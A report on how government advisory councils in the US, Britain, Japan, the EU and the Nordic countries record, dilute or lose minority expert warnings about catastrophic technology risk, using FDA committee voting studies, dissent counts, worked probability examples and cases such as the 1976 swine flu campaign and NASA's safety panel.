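# How government advisory councils treat minority expert warnings about catastrophic technology risk

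## What advisory councils do and what a minority warning is

An advisory council is a group of outside experts whom a government appoints to advise it but who have no power to decide. Such councils advise on vaccines, food additives, reactor safety, pathogen research and, more recently, artificial intelligence. They may be called committees, commissions, panels or boards. In this report, "ministry" means the department or agency that sponsors a council and receives its advice. The secretariat is the staff, often ministry employees, who prepare the council's agenda, papers, minutes and drafts. The mandate is the written statement of what the council may or must advise on.

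Council members often disagree about how dangerous a technology is. Usually the disagreement is small, and the council can resolve it with careful wording. It is harder when one or a few members think a disaster is much more likely than their colleagues do, and the council has to decide what to do with a judgement that most of its members reject.

Governments keep councils partly because officials do not know enough. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, describe the practical purpose of US committees as letting experts and affected parties exchange ideas and then make recommendations. Councils also lend legitimacy. According to *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* (2021), their authority comes from combining expertise with "a plausible degree of detachment from politics". Councils can also give officials political cover. The Congressional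 Research Service's *Creating a Federal Advisory Committee in the Executive Branch* lists, among the reasons for setting one up, the wish to take a controversial choice out of a highly charged political arena. Japan's Cabinet conceded in 1999 that its councils had been criticised as *kakuremino*, a cloak that hides the wearer. The concession opens the Cabinet Secretariat's *審議会等の整理合理化に関する基本的計画* (1999), a plan to reduce the number of councils and make clear who was responsible for decisions. A dissenting member is useful to a ministry that wants knowledge but mostly a drawback to one that wants cover, because a divided report gives a minister little protection.

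A standing council has a continuing mandate, unlike a group that forms to write one report and then dissolves. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Membership and Appointment Authority to Advisory Commissions, Boards, and Groups* (2025) similarly distinguishes between bodies that the US Congress creates for a one-time task and those that serve an ongoing purpose. A standing council can return to a risk as evidence builds up, but its members have a reason to avoid quarrels with the ministry because they want to preserve the relationship. A one-report group has less of a relationship to preserve, but it cannot check whether anyone acted on its advice after it dissolves. A continuing mandate also does not guarantee continuing work. The government ended the US advisory committee on long COVID before its first meeting, according to NPR's *Trump cuts to science advisory boards have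 long-lasting consequences, researchers say* (2026).

### Four advisory systems

Most US committees operate under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Stuessy and Marchsteiner report that there were 1,021 of these committees in the 2023 fiscal year, 58% of them required by statute. The Act, as published in the United States Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), calls for a membership "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", public notice of meetings, open sessions and detailed minutes. Officials may close a session if they give written reasons. A federal officer must chair or attend every meeting, may adjourn it and, except for committees that advise the President, approves the agenda in advance. Committees created by the President or an agency lapse after two years unless their creator renews them. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip,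 Defying Agency Advice* reports that about 160 committees, roughly 15% of the total, were eliminated in 2025. Open meetings at the health department fell to 91 that year, from an annual average of 255 over the previous ten years, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* (2026). The White House told NPR that the dissolved committees were redundant, unnecessary or ineffective.

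British scientific advisory committees follow the *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), which is government guidance, not law. It covers both councils that advise on all of a ministry's science and committees that advise on a single topic. Members serve as individuals and do not represent an employer or interest group. The ministry funds the committee, usually writes its terms of reference, and commonly supplies its secretariat, which must still act impartially. Committees should publish agendas and minutes, but the minutes generally do not attribute views to named people, and public meetings are optional. Under the code, committees should also flag future concerns within their remit, and chairs are responsible for ensuring that "unorthodox and contrary scientific views" get proper consideration. In *Food Standards Agency*, a statement to Parliament, a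 health minister announced that four food committees would become "departmental expert committees" and lose their status as separate public bodies, but keep the same remit, secretariat and members (Dalton, 2026).

Japanese ministries consult councils known as *shingikai*, which a 1948 law provides for. In July 2012 there were 118 formal councils, along with informal ones too numerous to count, according to *Councils, policy analysis and policy evaluation* (2022), a chapter on Japanese government. Their legal purposes are to fill gaps in official knowledge, reflect public opinion and make administration fair. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' guidelines, *審議会等の運営に関する指針*, ask for balanced membership, limit terms to two years in principle (with reappointment possible up to ten), and sharply restrict the appointment of former officials. The Cabinet or a minister makes the final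 decision. Appointment procedures differ with the council's standing. A table from the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2009) shows that the health minister appointed all 26 members of the Social Security Council, while the prime minister needed the consent of both houses of parliament to appoint the five full-time members of the Nuclear Safety Commission, which had 70 staff. Political scientists have long complained that council discussions follow a script that officials wrote. The chapter's abstract suggests this is because most members can do little more than check the data that officials present.

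The European Union has several kinds of advisory body. The European Commission, its executive, convenes expert groups and runs scientific committees, and agencies such as the European Food Safety Authority have their own panels. The scientific panels assess risks, and the Commission and the member states decide what to do about them. Panel scientists serve in a personal capacity, but they still face pressure from national interests. *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* cites research by Hauray and Urfalino showing that EU advisers coped with that pressure by basing their decisions on scientific arguments alone, setting aside each country's social and economic priorities. The EU has since added a scientific panel for AI.

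### Warnings, opinions and ratification

A minority warning is a judgement by fewer than half of a council's members, or of the relevant experts, that a risk is markedly greater than the majority believes. For example, two members of a twelve-person council issue a minority warning if they put the chance of a reactor accident at ten times their colleagues' figure. An outside scientist whose higher estimate most specialists reject also issues one, but cannot argue for it as a council member.

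A minority opinion is a written dissent that members attach to a council's report or publish beside it. A warning may never become a minority opinion, because a member may raise an alarm in a meeting, find no support and let the matter drop. A minority opinion may also contain no warning, since the dissenting members may think the majority has exaggerated the danger.

Ratification is a council's endorsement of a position that the ministry already held and the council had no real chance of changing. Councils are often accused of it. When the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed the government's vaccine advisers in 2025, he called their panel a "rubber stamp" for the pharmaceutical industry. A former head of science policy at the National Institutes of Health told *Nature* that the administration was using its reconstituted committees "to certify policy actions the administration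 wants to take".

A council's agreement with its ministry does not prove that it merely ratified the ministry's decision. Both may have read the same evidence and correctly reached the same conclusion. A ministry may also guess what its council will say and change its plan before asking, in which case the council has influenced the plan but the record shows only agreement. Agreement is ratification when the council could not have given a different answer. Useful evidence includes whether the ministry had already announced its decision, whether the council saw alternatives, and whether the draft changed after members objected. For Japan, Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Executive Capacity* leaves open whether councils shape policy or legitimise existing plans, and suggests that the answer may vary by case.

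The American swine flu campaign of 1976 shows how hard this distinction can be to make. After a small outbreak at an army base, a committee of vaccine advisers recommended producing a vaccine but not giving it to the public. The director of the Centers for Disease Control became convinced that mass immunisation was necessary, and telephoned the members to ask whether they would oppose it. *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* recounts that all of them agreed or acquiesced. Any member could have objected, but the director had already made up his mind, and the telephone calls gave members no chance to hear each other's doubts.

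### Why catastrophic risks are hard for committees

A catastrophic technology risk is a chance, usually a small one, that a technology will cause losses so large that a society recovers slowly or not at all. Examples include a reactor accident that makes a region uninhabitable and a pandemic that begins in a laboratory. Warnings about AI fall mostly into two categories.

Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The resulting harm may be unintentional.

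Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to cause harm, as in an AI-assisted cyberattack or biological attack. The technology may work exactly as its makers intended.

Committees are good at weighing evidence, but there is little evidence about catastrophic technology risks. Suppose most members of a council put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000, while one member puts it at 1 in 100. The expected loss (the probability multiplied by the size of the loss) is a hundred times greater on the second view. Now suppose thirty years pass without a disaster. The chance of that is 99.7% if the majority is right and about 74% if the lone member is right. Thirty years of safety therefore favour the majority by only about 1.35 to 1, which is far too little to settle a hundredfold disagreement. The members have to argue from models, near misses and analogies, and experts can disagree about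 all of these in good faith.

Committees tend to report what the evidence supports best, and an unlikely disaster rarely meets that standard. *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* points out that an unlikely outcome can still dominate a decision if the loss would be large enough, so a report that leaves it out for lack of strong evidence may omit what the reader most needed. The philosopher Gregor Betz has proposed that advisers can stay neutral by stating the uncertainty openly and softening each claim until the evidence puts it beyond reasonable doubt. This protects the committee from error, but it can also produce a sentence so mild that both a lone dissenter and the majority could sign it, and a minister who read it would not learn that they disagreed.

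### Two ways to be wrong

A government can err by ignoring a true warning or by acting on a false one. Making one of these errors less often usually means making the other more often. If a precaution costs C and would entirely prevent a loss L, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when the probability of the disaster is greater than C divided by L. If the loss is a thousand times the cost, the threshold is one in a thousand. A government that followed this rule would take many precautions against disasters that never came, so a list of false alarms would not show that it had acted foolishly.

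But under this rule, anyone can make a warning look decisive by inflating L, so the probability still needs support. Precautions can also do harm. The 1976 campaign vaccinated 40 million Americans at a cost of $135 million, but the pandemic never came, and the vaccine was associated with a higher risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nervous system disease.

Britain's response to COVID-19 in early 2020 is closer to the opposite error. The government's modelling advisers forecast between 250,000 and 500,000 deaths, yet its main scientific advisory group recommended no strict measures until late March. Members later said in interviews that they had not seriously considered a lockdown, partly because they thought it was politically unacceptable. Neither episode is a clear example of a minority warning, because the 1976 alarm came from the official in charge and the 2020 forecast from the government's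 own modellers. Still, they show that both errors happen and that advisers can rule out an option before any minister has refused it.

There is disagreement over who should decide whether missing a real hazard is worse than raising a false alarm. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that advisers have a moral duty to consider the consequences of being wrong. If evidence linking an air pollutant to deaths is uncertain, she says, they should stress the danger because missing a real hazard would be worse. *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* replies that this example works because society has already settled how to trade lives against profits in environmental regulation. Society may not have settled that question for a new technology, and advisers who set the threshold for a warning are then making a political choice. This is a reason to show ministers the minority's estimate as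 well as the majority's, even if the minority is probably wrong. Without both, ministers cannot apply a more cautious threshold to the range of expert opinion.

### The route a warning takes

A warning has to get through six steps before a government has dealt with it, and it can fail at any of them even if no one has refuted it.

1. **Appointment.** Someone chooses the members. If nobody who takes the risk seriously has a seat, the warning must come from outside.
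2. **Question.** The mandate and the agenda determine what the council discusses. A council with instructions to compare two reactor designs may never ask whether to build either.
3. **Draft.** Members or the secretariat write the text, and whoever holds the pen decides whether the danger appears in the summary, in an appendix or nowhere.
4. **Settlement.** The members reach a common position by consensus, by vote or through a summary from the chair. A minority may keep its own wording, trade it for a milder sentence, or give way.
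5. **Publication.** The council or the ministry releases the report, with or without the dissent. A warning that stays in a confidential file reaches only the officials who can open it.
6. **Answer.** The ministry accepts the advice, rejects it or says nothing. A duty to respond is a rule that the ministry must answer advice publicly and give reasons if it rejects it. Without one, silence costs the ministry little.

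## How often councils depart from the ministry's line

Minority warnings are hard to count because many are never written down. Researchers have instead counted how often members attach a dissent to a report and how often a ministry's decision matches its council's vote. The dissent figures come from commissions of inquiry in Norway and Sweden, and the vote figures come from the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on medicines. Japanese councils have long been suspected of simply ratifying the ministry's line, but the evidence there is mostly qualitative.

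### Dissent in Norwegian and Swedish commissions

Norway's government appoints a commission when it wants a proposal on a particular problem. The Cabinet approves the mandate and the members, who are typically officials, academics and representatives of organised interests. The commission publishes a report, in which members can record a dissent, and then dissolves.

The conference paper *A Hidden Epistocracy on Public Committees?* examined 256 of these reports from 1996 to 2009 and found that academics dissented significantly less than other members.

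Academics may dissent less because they want to appear disinterested, but the same wish could lead them to dissent more, since dissent shows independence from politics. The paper puts more weight on how the commissions work. Officials and interest representatives answer to superiors or constituencies, while academics have no such ties and argue as part of their job. Academics may therefore win their points before the report is finished and have no reason left to dissent. A low dissent rate would then be a sign of influence, but if academics are merely reticent, it means that some of their doubts go unrecorded.

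It matters which explanation is right, because the member who warns about a technology will often be an academic specialist. The dissents that do appear may have little to do with danger. A trade union that dissents from a pension proposal, for example, is telling the government what it will fight, so a high dissent rate would not prove that a system is good at getting warnings reported.

Reservations and dissenting opinions in Swedish commissions declined dramatically between 1990 and 2016, according to *Det statliga kommittéväsendets förändring* (Lundberg, Pronin and Dahlström, 2019), which covers all 2,087 commissions appointed in that period that produced proposals or explicit recommendations. Over the same years, governments gave commissions more directives and appointed fewer politicians and more civil servants. By 2016 only about 3% of commissions included politicians from several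 parties, and about 90% were special investigations, in which one person is responsible for the conclusions. Cross-party commissions had once made up about half of all inquiries, according to *The dramatic decline of parliamentary commissions*, SNS's summary of the same research.

Dissent could have fallen in Sweden even if experts disagreed as much as before. A lone investigator has no colleagues who could dissent, a narrower mandate leaves less to dispute, and people likely to dissent may never join.

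Differences in membership also make it risky to rank countries by dissent rate. *Experts in governance* (Policy & Politics, 2025) describes a study of more than 6,700 commissions and 73,000 members in Norway, Denmark, Sweden and Finland between 1971 and 2018, which found that academics' participation differed markedly between the four countries. If academics everywhere dissent as rarely as they do in Norway, a country that appoints more of them will record fewer dissents even when its commissions are just as divided.

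### Votes and decisions on American medicines

The FDA's advisory committees offer a more direct measure of disagreement. Their members, mostly scientists and doctors, usually vote in public on a specific question, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The agency, the equivalent of the ministry here, then makes its own decision.

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, compared committee recommendations with the FDA's actions for 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The two differed 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those disagreements the FDA was stricter, usually because it held back a product that the committee had supported. Disagreement was more common when the committee was divided. Conflicts of interest among members, statements by public speakers and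 media coverage made no detectable difference.

A later study, *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023), covered only drugs and used the minutes of 409 meetings held between 2010 and 2021. The FDA's action agreed with 262 of the 298 votes that could be compared with a later action (88%). The agency followed positive votes on new drugs more often than negative ones. By November 2022 it had approved 142 of the 147 drugs that received a positive vote (97%) and withheld approval from 40 of the 60 that received a negative one (67%).

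The timing of the FDA's decisions suggests that it gives weight to negative votes as well as positive ones. One year after the vote, the agency had followed 85% of the positive votes and 88% of the negative ones. In many cases, a negative vote delayed a drug's approval without preventing it. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one, which is long enough for new trial results to arrive.

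Timing also explains why the two studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA or its advisers are more cautious. Zhang and colleagues found the agency strict, while Daval and colleagues found it more inclined than its advisers to approve. But in Daval and colleagues' data, after one year the FDA had held back 22 drugs with positive votes and approved only eight with negative votes. By November 2022, it was holding back five drugs with positive votes and had approved 20 with negative votes. The disagreements in Zhang and colleagues' study also became fewer over time. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, reports that the FDA at first refused 48 new products its committees had backed, and later approved 29 of them.

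A late approval overruled the committee only if new evidence had not answered its objection, and the FDA seldom asked the committee whether it had. The agency held a second committee vote on only eight new drugs. The committee switched from opposing approval to supporting it for six of them and supported approval of the other two both times, and the FDA then approved all eight. Members who had opposed other drugs usually had no chance to judge the new data before the agency approved them.

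The FDA has sometimes approved drugs against its advisers' vote. A committee voted 8 to 5 to delay approval of selinexor, a cancer drug, until the results of a trial were available, but the FDA approved it in 2019 without them. Brennan quotes one critic, the physician Vinay Prasad, who pointed to an 8.9% rate of fatal adverse events attributed to the drug in the clinical trial. The FDA also approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's treatment, after a nearly unanimous vote against it.

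The losing side of a vote occasionally gets the result it wanted. In 2018 a committee supported the drug volanesorsen by 12 votes to 8, but the FDA never approved it. The eight may not have persuaded the agency, which had its own reviewers. Still, the FDA could see from the published count that two-fifths of its advisers were unconvinced, which it could not have learned from a bare statement that the committee supported approval.

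### When the committee recommends a safety measure

Votes on new drugs are an imperfect guide to how councils treat warnings, because the committee is judging a manufacturer's application. A vote against a drug rejects the company's case and need not embarrass the agency. This may help to explain why the committees were willing to vote against 66 of the 219 new drugs they considered (30%). An adviser who objects to a programme that the ministry designed is in a less comfortable position.

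Votes on medicines already on sale are a closer comparison. The committee may recommend a new warning, a restriction or a withdrawal, and accepting that advice can mean the FDA has to admit that an earlier decision needs correction. Zhang and colleagues studied 27 such meetings and found that the FDA disagreed with the committee in 13. In 12 of those, it failed to carry out a recommended safety measure within a year.

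Daval and colleagues found much more agreement, with the FDA following 23 of 26 safety votes. The gap may be because the earlier study counted a measure that took longer than a year as a refusal, the two periods only partly overlap, and the studies selected and classified votes differently. Neither sample is large, but in both, disagreement nearly always ran in the same direction. In all three cases where Daval and colleagues found disagreement, the FDA declined to act, for instance when a committee recommended changes to the dosage instructions for acetaminophen, a common painkiller.

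The agency sometimes set these warnings aside or took more than a year to act on them, even though a majority of the committee supported them. Neither study tracked what happened to safety concerns held by only a minority of members.

*Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers limited evidence on whether permanent members vote differently from temporary members, who join particular meetings for their expertise. It covers 88 meetings on drugs, in which half of the voters were temporary members. The FDA's action within a year matched 85.2% of the committees' recommendations. The majority view among temporary members matched the FDA's action in 87.5% of meetings, compared with 80.7% for permanent members, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

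In 12 meetings, a majority of the permanent members, but not of the temporary members, disagreed with the FDA. In seven of those, the permanent members' majority had opposed a drug or new use that the agency later approved. Only once did the temporary members' majority alone oppose something that was later approved. Perhaps a continuing seat makes people more willing to object, or perhaps the two groups had different expertise, which the study could not take into account. The figures don't support the idea that permanent members are more compliant.

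### The argument over Japan's councils

Frank Schwartz's *Advice and Consent* (1998), a book on the politics of consultation in Japan, found that the country's advisory councils, or *shingikai*, vary more than their reputation suggests. They are the usual example of councils that only ratify, and critics call them a cloak for decisions that officials have already taken. A meeting may be smooth and unanimous because officials dictated the outcome, or because the members bargained over it beforehand and met to confirm a deal. Only the first is ratification, but the minutes could look the same in both cases.

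Still, evidence that some councils have influence does not show that they would listen to a lone expert on a technical danger. A union or an industry association can threaten to obstruct a law, which gives a ministry a practical reason to bargain with it, but a seismologist who thinks a reactor site is unsafe can only argue the point. A council could bargain hard over wages and still treat safety as a formality, as many people suspect because of the Fukushima accident of 2011. The qualitative work is enough to correct the claim that *shingikai* always ratify the ministry's line, but it does not measure how often they depart from it, so it gives no basis for assuming that Japan's councils agree with their ministries more often than the FDA's committees agree with the FDA.

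### What the figures cannot show

Daval and colleagues give three possible explanations for the 88% agreement rate. The FDA may often find its advisers convincing. The advisers may be good at predicting what the FDA was going to do anyway. Or the FDA may organise the committee in a way that favours the decision it wants. The committee influences the decision only under the first explanation, but all three would produce the same agreement rate.

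Ministries also choose what to ask and when. The number of FDA drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that committees reviewed more than half of new drugs before approval in 2010, but only 6% in 2021. RAPS's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval* reports that researchers questioned whether the agency had stable, transparent criteria for deciding which drugs to refer. The FDA's vaccine committee once declined to endorse a third dose of a COVID-19 vaccine for the general population. A few months later the agency authorised that dose without reconvening the committee.

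*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, attributes this pattern to strategy, with the agency using committees for public legitimacy and avoiding reconvening them before a controversial reversal. Other possible explanations include the cost of meetings, greater reliance on the agency's own reviewers, and the pandemic. The motive makes little difference to how the statistics should be interpreted, because an agency that stops consulting committees when it expects them to disagree can keep its agreement rate high without overruling them.

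An agency can also stop asking its committees for votes. In February 2023 the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, told an industry meeting that committees did not exist "to produce gladiator votes", according to the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. He said they existed to give advice and that full-time civil servants should decide on approval. A discussion can convey doubts that a yes-or-no vote leaves out, but without a vote, members don't have to take a position in public, and the agency can decide afterwards what the committee thought.

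The wording of a question or mandate also affects the answer. Some FDA committees voted on whether to approve a drug, and others on whether to delay approval until a trial had finished. *Political and administrative control of expert groups* (Hesstvedt and Christensen, 2021) combined data on 413 Norwegian commissions that reported between 1990 and 2018 with 26 interviews of civil servants and academics. None of the civil servants could recall a minister intervening while a commission was at work. Politicians had less need to intervene because they had already shaped the mandate and the membership. One civil servant described a commission on a health programme whose instructions made it fairly explicit that it should propose cuts.

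Drafts can change before anyone votes or signs. In the same interviews, a researcher described how the secretariat, which ministry officials often staff, rewrote a chapter between meetings, removing points the members had agreed on and adding new ones. The final report shows no conflict whether members notice such a change and get the text restored or fail to notice it.

Members also anticipate what a ministry will accept, and the more they adjust their advice in advance, the less disagreement the record shows. A member who expects to lose may settle for a milder sentence in the main text or save the argument for later. The British advisers who barely considered a lockdown in early 2020 left no dissent for a researcher to count.

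Even a recorded vote is a poor measure of how worried a member is. Audrey Zhang, lead author of the 2019 study, told Brennan that reducing each meeting to a single question would miss members who hesitated as they voted. This is a serious loss when the risk is catastrophic, because two members may both vote in favour even though their estimates of the danger differ a hundredfold.

Finally, few of these councils dealt with catastrophes. A Scottish Parliament report on Scandinavian inquiries cites a count of 3,010 Swedish inquiries appointed between 1990 and 2016. Only 16 or 17 resembled the investigative inquiries that Britain holds into past failures, and most of the others developed policy. The FDA's committees deal with deadly risks, but they usually have clinical trials to work from, and more evidence arrives once patients take the drug. A council that advises on a rare disaster has less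 evidence and may never learn whether it was right. The drug figures cannot show whether this would make its members more willing to defer to the ministry or give them more to argue about.

### What a council's approval is worth

A council's endorsement is weaker evidence that a plan is safe the more often the council would also endorse a dangerous one. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

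Suppose that 5% of a ministry's plans are dangerous, and that its council endorses 95% of the safe plans and 80% of the dangerous ones. Out of 10,000 plans, the council would endorse 9,025 of the 9,500 safe ones and 400 of the 500 dangerous ones, or 9,425 in total. An endorsement therefore lowers the chance that a plan is dangerous from 5% to about 4.2% (400 divided by 9,425).

The council objects to the remaining 575 plans, of which 100, or about 17%, are dangerous. An objection therefore more than triples the estimated chance that a plan is dangerous, while an endorsement lowers it by less than one percentage point.

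Two other imaginary councils make the comparison clearer. One is much better at spotting danger, and the other objects to about 6% of plans at random.

| Illustrative council | Safe plans endorsed | Dangerous plans endorsed | All plans endorsed | Chance of danger after endorsement | Chance of danger after objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 95% | 80% | 94% | 4.2% | 17% |
| Discerning | 95% | 20% | 91% | 1.1% | 46% |
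| Random | 94% | 94% | 94% | 5% | 5% |

The three councils endorse nearly the same share of plans, but the discerning council's approval rules out most of the danger, while the random council's rules out none. A government therefore can't determine how far to trust its advisers from studies of dissent and voting alone. It would also need to know which plans the council objected to and how those plans turned out, and that information barely exists for rare disasters.

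In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) built a statistical model of FDA committees from meeting transcripts and found that deliberation made decisions significantly more accurate. This is indirect evidence that a council's endorsement should count for more when it follows real debate among the members than when a ministry asks each of them separately, as the US government did by telephone in the swine flu campaign of 1976.

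How a government should respond to the agreeable council's verdict depends on how much a precaution costs relative to the disaster it would prevent. If the precaution costs a tenth as much, it is worth taking when the chance of disaster is above 10%. With an initial estimate of 5%, the government would not take it, and an endorsement would not change that decision. An objection raises the estimate to 17%, so the government should then take the precaution. If the disaster is so large that the threshold is 1%, the government should take the precaution even after an endorsement, which lowers the estimate only to 4.2%. An endorsement would change the decision only if the threshold were between 4.2% and 5%.

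Of the agreeable council's 575 objections, 475 concern safe plans and are therefore mistaken. Ignoring the objections would still be an error when the possible loss is large, because a 17% chance of disaster can justify an expensive investigation. The council's approval is very weak evidence that a plan is safe, so a minister who receives it should be barely less worried than before and has no good reason to drop a precaution.

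## Who is chosen, and who can be removed

The value of a council's approval depends on who its members are. In most systems, the ministry that receives the advice also chooses the members and can usually remove them. A minority warning may therefore fail because nobody who holds that view was appointed, or because the member who held it was removed.

### From nomination to dismissal

In the United States, an agency that needs committee members may invite public nominations or approach people it already knows. The head of the agency then appoints the members, unless a statute gives the choice to someone else.

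The legal requirement for a fair balance of viewpoints applies when members are chosen. According to *Pseudo-Science and Bad Law*, a legal commentary by Parenteau and Orford, regulations require the agency to explain in a "membership balance plan" how it will meet the requirement. But the Act does not say which viewpoints count. A committee on reactor safety could be balanced between power companies and environmental groups and still have no member who thinks a serious accident is likely.

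Some statutes set more specific rules for membership. Feinstein and Hemel (2020) note in *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* that workplace safety committees must represent employers and workers equally, and that five of the ten members of a committee on a Colorado conservation area must live in or near three named counties. Rules like these reserve seats by employer, profession or address, but not for someone who thinks the danger is greater than most experts believe.

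Most US committees lapse after two years unless the agency renews them, so members' terms effectively last two years too, though a statute can set a different length. An agency head can usually dismiss one member or all of them before their terms end.

A legislature can limit a ministry's choice of members. Japan's parliament had to consent to the full-time members of the Nuclear Safety Commission. The US Congress made the Advisory Committee on Student Financial Assistance much harder than usual for the education department to control. The education secretary chose only three of its 11 members, and congressional leaders of both parties chose the other eight. The committee also had its own budget and hired its own staff. Feinstein and Hemel think this design could work for a few important committees but not for all of them, because four congressional leaders filling more than 75,000 seats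 with two-year terms would each have to make over 25 appointments a day.

### The chance of getting a seat

Even a neutral selection process can leave a minority view unrepresented. Suppose that 10% of the experts in a large field hold a view, and that a ministry picks 12 of the field's experts at random. The chance that none of the 12 holds the view is 0.9¹², or about 28%. The chance that exactly one does is 12 × 0.1 × 0.9¹¹, or about 38%, and the chance that two or more do is about 34%.

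If 10% of experts hold a view and a council's 12 members are drawn at random from those experts, the view gets an average of 1.2 seats, but in two draws out of three it gets one seat or none. A lone member has no like-minded colleague to second an objection or to continue the argument when that member misses a meeting. Smaller councils are more likely to exclude the view entirely, which happens 48% of the time with seven members. A council would need 22 members to have a 90% chance of including at least one person who holds the view.

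Ministries choose members for seniority, relevant experience and a reputation for working well with others, rather than at random. Each of these criteria can change a view's odds of getting a seat without anyone intending to exclude it. If 3% of the people who meet the ministry's criteria hold the view, it has a 69% chance of getting no seat. If the ministry looks for people who have studied the particular danger, and 20% of them hold the view, that chance falls to 7%.

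| Share of the eligible pool that holds the view | No seat | One seat | Two or more seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| 5% | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| 10% | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| 20% | 7% | 21% | 73% |

An official who knows the candidates' opinions can exclude a view from the council by passing over everyone who holds it, or guarantee its inclusion by reserving a seat for someone who does. The official can even fill the whole council with people who hold the view. If 10% of experts held it, a random draw of five people would produce such a council only once in 100,000 draws on average.

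### Independence and expertise

The people who know most about a dangerous technology often work for the industry that builds it. They know which parts tend to fail and which near misses were never made public. They may also lose money or their careers if the council recommends restrictions. Excluding them protects the council's independence but leaves it with members who may not understand the technology well enough to notice a problem.

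US law generally bars committee members who serve as temporary government employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the appointing official can waive the rule if the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. Members who openly represent an interest group are not subject to this rule. At the time of Feinstein and Hemel's study, about half the members of a committee advising the Treasury's financial research office came from financial firms or related organisations.

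A conflict-of-interest rule can also change which opinions are represented on a council. Suppose 80% of a field's specialists work for the industry, and 5% of these insiders and 30% of the outsiders think a disaster is likely, which is 10% of the field overall. If the ministry excludes insiders and picks 12 outsiders at random, the chance that no member holds this view is about 1%. If it picks 12 insiders at random instead, the chance is about 54%.

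Neither council is obviously better. The insiders may worry less because they understand the safeguards, or because their salaries depend on the technology, and nobody can tell which from the difference in opinion alone. A ministry that appoints both insiders and outsiders at least gives the members a chance to find out, since outsiders can ask what the insiders know, and insiders have to explain their confidence to people who don't work for the same employer.

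Officials also have to decide what counts as a conflict of interest. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), announced that scientists who received EPA grants could no longer sit on its scientific advisory panels. A grant gives a scientist a reason to stay on good terms with the agency, but the rule mainly affected academics. That same month Pruitt chose Tony Cox, a consultant whose past clients included Exxon Mobil and the American Petroleum Institute, to chair the agency's air quality committee. Feinstein and Hemel recount that the grant rule led two more members to leave the committee.

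### Do committees follow the president's politics?

Feinstein and Hemel tested whether the balance requirement prevents administrations from appointing people who share their politics. They drew a random sample of 2,500 people from the 334,248 who served on US advisory committees between the 1997 and 2017 fiscal years, leaving out most grant-review panels. They looked each person up in a database that estimates political views from campaign donations, on a scale from roughly −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative). They found scores for 1,081 people, or 43% of the sample.

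The committees leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones. Having Barack Obama rather than George W. Bush as president was associated with a shift of about 0.61 points in a new appointee's score. For comparison, 0.63 points separated Susan Collins, a moderate Republican senator, from Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a former chair of the Democratic National Committee. Appointees' politics did not track those of the current Congress or, for committees created by statute, those of the Congress that passed the statute.

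The scores don't cover the 57% of members without enough recorded donations, who may be less partisan. They also measure political views, not estimates of risk, so two engineers who give to different parties may agree about a reactor. The finding matters most for hazards on which opinion divides along party lines, because a change of president can then change which experts are in the minority on a council.

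The study also found that administrations used policy committees more at agencies whose career staff had different politics from their own. Republican administrations relied on them more at agencies with liberal staff, such as the EPA, and Democratic administrations at agencies with conservative staff, such as the Pentagon. Feinstein and Hemel conclude that political appointees use committees as a counterweight to civil servants.

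Such a counterweight can suppress a warning that comes from inside the ministry. Under George W. Bush, officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wanted to lower the threshold at which lead in children's blood counted as a concern. The administration added sympathetic experts to the committee on childhood lead poisoning, and the committee's report gave the administration reasons to resist the change. The agency lowered the threshold in 2012, under a different president and on the recommendation of a committee with different members.

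But a committee can also persuade a sceptical minister that the staff were right. In 2001 Christine Todd Whitman, the new Republican head of the EPA, withdrew a rule that cut the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, because she doubted that her staff had estimated the cost properly. An advisory working group found the estimate credible, and Whitman adopted the stricter limit. Pressure from Congress and a new report linking arsenic to cancer may also have influenced her. The advisers were able to check the cost calculation, but it is harder to check an estimate of the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

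### NASA's safety panel

Congress set up the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. It is a standing council that advises the head of NASA on hazards. In its annual report for 2000, the panel urged NASA to plan further ahead for the ageing space shuttles, so that safety would not erode.

In April 2001 NASA gave its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel a new charter that required the membership to rotate. Soon afterwards the agency asked five of the nine members and two consultants to step down, and a sixth member left at about the same time, according to the panel's *Annual Report for 2001* (2002). The sixth, retired admiral Bernard Kauderer, quit because he was upset at the removals, Broad and Hulse reported in the New York Times (*NASA Dismissed Advisers Who Warned About Safety*, 2003).

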